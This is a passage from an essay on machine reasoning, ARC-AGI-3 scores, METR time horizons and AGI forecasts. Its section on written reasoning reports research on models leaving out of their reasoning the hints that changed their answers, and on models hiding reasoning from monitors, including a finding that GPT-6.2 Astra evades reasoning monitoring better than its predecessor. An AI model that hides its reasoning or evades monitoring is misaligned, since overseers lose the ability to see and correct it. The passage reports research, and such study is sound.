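Nobody marks the steps themselves, but if attempts that include rechecking a sum succeed more often, rechecking becomes more common. DeepSeek trained an experimental version this way without first showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew much longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length.

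When all the attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be hard, but not so hard that every attempt fails. A program also has to be able to recognise a right answer, which is much easier in mathematics and coding than in a task like choosing a research topic.

Developers can also use more computation on each answer after training. On the same contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, a gain of nine points for 64 times the computation. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as a model reasons for longer.

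Extra reasoning wasn't enough at first to solve the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In March 2025, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). The top score in that year's competition was 24%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that the competition's defining theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system improves a program for a single puzzle over many rounds. This adds checking to the written steps, because the system needs a way to tell whether each attempt is better than the one before. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

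### Questions that catch hasty people

A lamp and a bulb cost 22 together, and the lamp costs 20 more than the bulb. Most people first think the bulb costs 2, but it costs 1. Psychologists use such questions to test whether people check their first answer.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023), Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models newly written problems of this kind and questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses and the ark. As the models grew, they more often gave the tempting wrong answers that hasty people give. The later versions behind ChatGPT mostly avoided these errors, often by writing out their working.

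A correct answer to a trick question is weak evidence of deliberate, or System 2, reasoning in a machine or a person. The ChatGPT models stayed accurate when the researchers stopped them from writing out the steps, so their quick, one-pass answers had improved too. Similarly, a maths teacher who has set the lamp question for years sees the answer at once.

Other trick questions kept fooling models for a while. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school math problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, though an early version of o1 lost much less than the weakest models. A pupil who has learned to use every number in a word problem would make the same mistake.

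All these models are now old, and tests that trip up a hasty reader are no longer very informative about the best systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It's hard to see how a system could get those answers from word associations alone. In 2025, Apple found in puzzle experiments that reasoning models broke down on long problems, but failing on long problems is different from being unable to reason at all.

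### Whether the written steps do the work

A model's written reasoning could have no influence on its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found signs of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

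Models trained to reason still often leave out of their written reasoning something that changed their answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to write a row of dots before answering, and it solved some artificial problems that it couldn't solve without the dots. Extra tokens can evidently allow more computation even when they mean nothing.

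People's explanations are unreliable too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. So a person or machine that leaves the real cause out of an explanation may still be able to reason, but the explanation shouldn't be taken at face value.

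In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished questions a model can settle in a single pass from those that need more sequential steps than one pass allows. When a single pass is enough, the text the model writes may be a rationalisation. When it isn't, the model has to store its intermediate results, mainly in the text. They found that on tasks of this second kind, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from someone who read the reasoning.

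Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing a step. Suppose a model is multiplying 47 by 86 and has written that 47 × 80 is 3,760. A researcher changes this to 3,860 and lets the model continue. If it answers 4,142, it used the written figure. If it answers 4,042 without comment, it probably got the product some other way. In tests like this on earlier models, the answer depended on the written reasoning for some tasks and barely at all for others.

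The evidence fits the view that models use written steps to work out the answers to hard problems, while the steps often play no real part in solving easy ones. Reading these steps may, however, be becoming a less reliable way for outsiders to follow a model's reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. That is a serious safety problem, but a model has to be reasoning in order to hide part of its reasoning.

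### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a benchmark made up of turn-based games. Unlike a mathematics problem, which states what to find, each game comes without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. People had solved all 135 games with no prior knowledge of them. The best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the foundation's paper, as revised in April, gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

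These scores don't give the share of games that a model finished. For each level that a machine completes, the score is

min[1, (h / a)²],

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time. A machine that needs 30 actions where that person needed 12 gets 0.16. Later levels count for more. Computation between moves costs nothing under this formula, so it favours a player who works things out before acting over one who presses buttons to see what happens.

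The record stood at 7.8% until July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores come from what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write.

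Astra's notes are some of the best evidence that it reasons deliberately. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and what order the actions had to come in. Its score also rose with the amount of reasoning, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. However, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at the low setting.

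Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games, and OpenAI cites this score when it claims to have saturated the test. That run used a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of earlier play when it gets long. Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison, and points out that the two figures come from different tests.

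OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. The gain from Sol to Astra is large under either set-up, but much smaller than a comparison that mixes the two suggests.

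The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, so retaining earlier work seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning at each move.

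With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. The median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten. The human players had no scratch pad either, so their figures partly measure how much they could hold in mind. They would presumably have done better with pencil and paper.

The games may also be less unfamiliar than they were. Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developers could have known the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games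 of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and players know when they have won.

### Research without an answer key

Research often lacks such an end point. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a model that can run programs, search the web and act on its own for long periods. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in data that make a model unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission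 to NeurIPS.

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every fault in their equipment. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers clearly rejected the two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

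A rejection from NeurIPS is, by itself, weak evidence about general intelligence. Most people couldn't write either paper. When the organisers once had two committees judge the same submissions, they found that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. The reviewers of these two papers also knew that a machine had written them, and had their own answers to the same questions.

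How the agents failed is more informative. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, having had some early success with the first method. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded a nine-page limit. A careful student with no special talent could have avoided these mistakes.

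The agents did check their work by having a separate copy of the model review each draft. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have tried a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the automatic reviewer was, because none of the papers it reviewed deserved to pass.

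Two papers are a very small sample. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but nobody has published the same test with Astra, which did much better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models.

OpenAI has much more data, though it is assessing its own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

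Newer figures from OpenAI use a different measure, the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. According to a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level.

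Constantin's gap has therefore closed for problems with definite answers and games with definite ends. In these cases, machines work through explicit steps, keep track of them and correct many of their own mistakes, often better than people who are concentrating. They are less reliable at judging whether a whole approach has failed or a result is worth having.

Training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek described needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and no such program exists for judging research ideas. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could be used to train better agents, in which case the same method might close more of the gap. Without one, developers would have to rely on human judgment, which is slow to collect, or hope that skill at checkable problems carries over to other problems.

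## What human limits imply for forecasts of AGI

Step 6 is the inference that AGI will arrive earlier if the target is easier to reach. How much earlier depends on how much easier the target is and how fast machines are approaching it, so a forecaster needs to measure people and machines on the same scale. Recent forecasts often use working time, meaning how long a person would need for the hardest tasks a machine can do.

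### Machines measured in human hours

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed such a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and notice ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI has to write large programs and become proficient in new fields. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

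This scale already allows for human limits, because it compares the machine with people working to a deadline, not with an ideal thinker. Those limits may also lower the bar for AGI. Nobody can keep a month's work in mind, so an engineer on a month-long project works for a few hours at a time and relies on notes and plans to connect one day with the next. Perhaps a machine that can do a day's work and leave good notes could manage the month as well, and the bar for AGI would then be an 8-hour task rather than one of about 160 hours.

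METR turned a similar idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and the average time they take becomes the length of each task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b].

P(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When the system finishes such a task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

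A blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which has the same title as the paper, gives GPT-2's horizon as two seconds. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released seven years after GPT-2. The horizon therefore doubled more than 14 times, or about once every six months. The paper itself found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

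METR's definition of a long task reveals a weakness in the case for the eight-hour bar. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the problems. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault, and understanding that fault requires knowing what has already failed. A worker can split such a task into days only if the notes preserve what the worker has learned.

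### From a lower bar to an earlier date

Suppose the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months. After m months it is H₀ × 2^(m/D), so it reaches a bar B after D × log₂(B/H₀) months. Dividing the bar by k brings that date forward by

D × log₂ k months.

Lowering the threshold from 160 hours to 8, a factor of 20, removes about 4.3 doublings. This makes the forecast date about 17 months earlier if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 30 months earlier if it doubles every seven. The shift doesn't depend on H₀, so forecasters who disagree about how good current systems are can still agree on its size.

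The height of the human standard affects forecasts less when progress is faster, so people who expect AGI soonest have the least reason to care about it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation from November 2026, which found that a benchmark index for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If a four-month doubling time shortened in the same proportion, the lower standard would bring AGI forward by only nine months.

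The formula also assumes that machines haven't already passed the lower bar. Opus 4.6 had passed it by February 2026, if METR's estimate was right. A forecaster who took eight hours literally would have to say that AGI had arrived by then, but few people think so. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. The people whose speed determines its task times are like new hires, who lack an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria that a program can check, unlike most of what people do at work.

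### How far to trust the trend

A horizon measured on software tasks tracks general intelligence only if other abilities improve with it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, which is more than lowering the bar saves. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, dividing the bar by 20 would bring the date forward by about seven years, but the original date would also be much later.

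A single date for AGI also leaves out the uncertainty about the starting point. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends differ by 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at a doubling time of four months, so the error in measuring one model is nearly as large as the effect of lowering the bar. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

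METR has since added much longer tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same weakness in their research agents, and a longer horizon on checkable tasks doesn't show that it has gone away.

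The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose more steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in the horizon. METR's earlier tasks stopped at around 16 hours, so nobody can assume that the steadier rise continues from 8 hours to 160.

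Progress can also be faster than past trends suggest. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. Answering this way is the closest a language model comes to being on autopilot, yet on those tasks its answers are about as good as half an hour of human effort. This result is much stronger than GPT-2's success with skimming readers, and it reflects the model's ability rather than people's failure to concentrate.

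### How often the machine has to succeed

A system fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and requiring more reliability moves the forecast date later. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. That gap is 3.4 doublings, which would take 14 months at a doubling time of four months and 24 months at seven. A forecaster who lowers the bar from 160 hours to 8 but requires 80% success instead of 50% therefore brings the date forward by less than one doubling time.

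The gap varies from model to model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, so its gap was about 2.5 doublings. tdko took the 80% figure as strong evidence against AI 2027, an influential scenario in which the 80% horizon was to reach four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon only two minutes longer than GPT-5's, although its 50% horizon was more than twice as long.

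Requiring a still higher success rate greatly shortens the calculated horizon. If the curve that fits Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80% also held at 99%, the model's horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. But the calculation illustrates how two people who require different success rates can disagree about whether the same model does hours of work or can't be trusted with a minute of it.

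Human limits matter here because people don't succeed 99% of the time either. In METR's original paper, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but only 286 of 558, or about half, at the longer ones. It would be unreasonable to require near-perfect reliability from a machine on tasks where skilled programmers often fail.

But not every failure shows that the person couldn't do the task. Some people gave up, some submitted wrong answers, and some ran out of time after eight hours. METR also paid extra for speed or success. The models had no time limit. With more time and a colleague to ask, these programmers might have finished many of the tasks they failed.

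Machine failures aren't all lapses either. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were a random slip, repeated attempts would give mixed results on nearly all the tasks. More attempts or a vote among them could help with the mixed third, but the consistent failures suggest that the model lacked something it needed.

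### Does the human baseline already include human lapses?

METR's task times include some time lost to inattention. A programmer who stares out of the window for ten minutes and then solves the task adds ten minutes to the time METR records. If she loses track of the problem and fails, METR leaves out her attempt, because it averages only the successful times. The average is a geometric mean, so three people who need 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. If a fourth person gave up but would have needed 8 hours, including that time would raise the task length to 2.8 hours, and a machine that completed the task would be credited with a longer one.

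*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that taking the omitted failed attempts into account raises the machines' horizons by 28–47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. For a forecaster whose threshold is a fixed number of hours, this makes the forecast date earlier by about six weeks to two months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by two and a half to four months if it doubles every seven.

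This is probably the best available estimate of how far human failures should move a forecast that already uses METR's data, and it is small. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Differences between people matter more. An error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, shifting forecast dates by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time and every date calculated from it.

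METR's sample consists of professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's own peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. If he is right, the baseline is uncertain and could be wrong in either direction. For example, programmers who know METR's staff might be better than average, while someone new to a codebase is much slower than the person who wrote it.

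A forecaster who already uses measured baselines should therefore learn little from the psychology of attention. If T is the arrival date, B the measured human performance and L what psychologists know about human limits, then, roughly,

P(T | B, L) = P(T | B).

The hours a programmer takes to finish a task already reflect a working memory of about four chunks, so a forecast that uses those hours and then lowers its estimate of the performance AGI requires because of that limit counts the limit twice. Similarly, a runner's time for the mile already reflects her short legs, so learning about them is no reason to revise it.

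The argument should change the forecast of anyone who has been using an unrealistic human baseline, such as the assumption that human-level AI must do a month's work without losing concentration or leaving a mistake uncorrected. A forecaster who learns how often skilled people fail at tasks of a few hours ought to lower that bar, and the formula gives the size of the change in months. But it's better to base the correction on people's results on the tasks in question, because how often people miss the gorilla in an attention experiment doesn't show whether k should be 2 or 20.

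### What forecasters are dating

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show how much the expected date of AGI depends on its definition. In July 2026, forecasters there expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weak version has to pass a typed Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. The stronger version needs more knowledge and programming skill, and it has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound and control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car. The four-year gap is not surprising, since manual dexterity is harder to achieve in machines than good exam performance.

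The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 used a definition of AGI that is harder to meet in some ways, a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The often-quoted median date of 2050 is conditional on this happening. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The institute's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047 on the same condition.

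Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) also considers AI that could automate all white-collar work, a standard fairly similar to the institute's. In November their group, the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The six months between the two forecasts may explain part of the gap, but most of it must reflect different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

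The AI Futures Project also provides an example of a forecaster lowering the capability he thought was required. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues brought forward their date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the 80% horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one. On the simple formula, with his four-month doubling time, that cut accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months, although the group's actual model is more complicated.

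He lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because he had learned something about programmers' attention. By August the group was less sure that a horizon was the right requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Nobody can work out the effect of dividing the required horizon by k without knowing what that horizon was.

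The larger change came in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. All the forecasters in the new update expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under half, and thinks some people are overreacting. He also complains that people use "timelines" for dates as different as the arrival of a certain capability, the point when people can no longer change course, and human extinction.

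### Views on human generality don't fix the date

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether human intelligence is general, but this tells us little about when they expect AGI. LeCun, who says it is not, dismisses talk of AGI in a year or two, but in October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Hassabis gave a similar range at Davos in January 2026, when he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it might be five to ten years away (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

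LeCun's and Hassabis's reasons concern what machines lack, so evidence that people's minds wander wouldn't require either of them to change his date. LeCun told his audience at Davos that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and he has founded a company to build systems that can. Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and he named learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

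Hassabis's caution also comes from his demanding definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. An AI that solved famous mathematical problems wouldn't qualify unless it could also come up with important conjectures of its own. An individual accountant wouldn't meet this definition either, so the lapses of ordinary accountants are irrelevant to when AGI of this kind will arrive.

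Shane Legg also believes in general intelligence, but he sets a lower bar for AGI and gives an earlier date. The Decoder reports his view that a "minimal AGI", able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. He had already given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview, eight years before GPT-2 was released.

Porby's median in 2022 was about 2030. Of the four, porby comes closest to the argument from human limits, with the "first, not best" point, but based the date mainly on what language models could already do. Hassabis, Legg and porby could all accept the same account of human attention without changing their forecasts.

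### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Human limits also appear in a case against early AGI. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a forum post from 2021, collects the best arguments its author could find for a view the author rejects, a practice called steelmanning. One section, headed "The human intelligence is not general", cites the novelist Robert Heinlein, who wrote that a human being should be able to change a diaper, plan an invasion, write a sonnet and set a bone, and that specialisation is for insects. According to the post, no such people exist.

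The post, like later work by Goldfeder and colleagues, stresses that people can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks. For example, even the cleverest physicist couldn't work out relativity from one picture of a bent blade of grass. On this view, nature has never produced a truly general intelligence, so there is no natural example to show that one is possible, as stars show that fusion is. Building one could take more resources than evolution used to produce people, or could be impossible.

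Daniel's 2015 comment started from the same premise as the post. He inferred that a human-level machine might be easier to build than an AGI, and the post infers that an AGI would be harder to build than a human-level machine, which is the same claim. The two seem opposed only because "AGI" can mean either a machine like a person or a machine far beyond one. The post's argument gives no reason to expect a delay in reaching human-level intelligence, and the argument from human limits suggests an easier task only if human-level intelligence is the target.

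A commenter objected on more practical grounds that an AI that could do everything an average person can, but ten times as fast, would transform the economy whether or not it was general in the strict sense. The author agreed, and added that easy copying might be enough without the extra speed, or that a machine might need only a small subset of human abilities to have the same effect. The author expected AGI within a decade or two.

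### When AI changes people's work

The commenter's point separates the date of AGI from the date of large practical effects. A company deciding whether to use a machine doesn't ask whether it is generally intelligent. It asks whether the work will be cheaper or better. Suppose a task takes an employee T hours, the machine succeeds with probability p, and someone needs c hours to check the result. If a failed attempt is useless and the employee has to start again, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)T. The machine saves time whenever

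c < pT.

A machine that succeeds half the time at a four-hour task saves an employee time if checking its work takes less than two hours. If checking takes 15 minutes, the employee spends an average of 2 hours 15 minutes instead of 4 hours, including the time to redo failed tasks. Such a machine could change an industry long before anyone would call it AGI. If checking takes as long as doing the work, as it may for a legal opinion or a research plan, the same machine saves no time. Human limits can also delay the benefit, because the output is reliable only if the reviewer catches the mistakes, and a tired reviewer who skims will miss them.

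AI must meet a much higher standard to replace the people altogether. A customer of an accounting firm doesn't depend on one accountant's attention. If two people each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, only about one error in a hundred gets past both. Firms also have records, deadlines and colleagues who remember why a client's invoices look odd. So for many large effects, AI should be compared with attentive experts in an organisation, and that standard doesn't fall by a third because one person is distracted for a third of the day.

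AI systems seem to have much shorter time horizons on this work than on METR's tasks, but those horizons are growing nearly as fast. The evidence comes from OpenAI's estimates of success rates on its own research tasks, which rose between March and October 2026, as the last section described. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these rates, with each task placed in the middle of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling about every five months. The estimate is crude, since each curve rests on only two percentages and the March figure lies below the range of the data.

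In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads the data more pessimistically. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. Both readings could be right, because a system can get better at tasks it sometimes completes while remaining unreliable at nearly everything, and many employers need reliability.

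Gains for individuals also shrink on their way through an organisation. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI made a share s of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the overall speed would be

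1 / [(1 − s) + s/12],

which equals 1.9 when s is about 0.52. Self-reports from informal polls are weak evidence, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, not all of it. But the calculation shows how a very large gain on half the work can less than double the speed of the whole. It also shows that large effects needn't wait for AGI, since people at Anthropic still direct the research.
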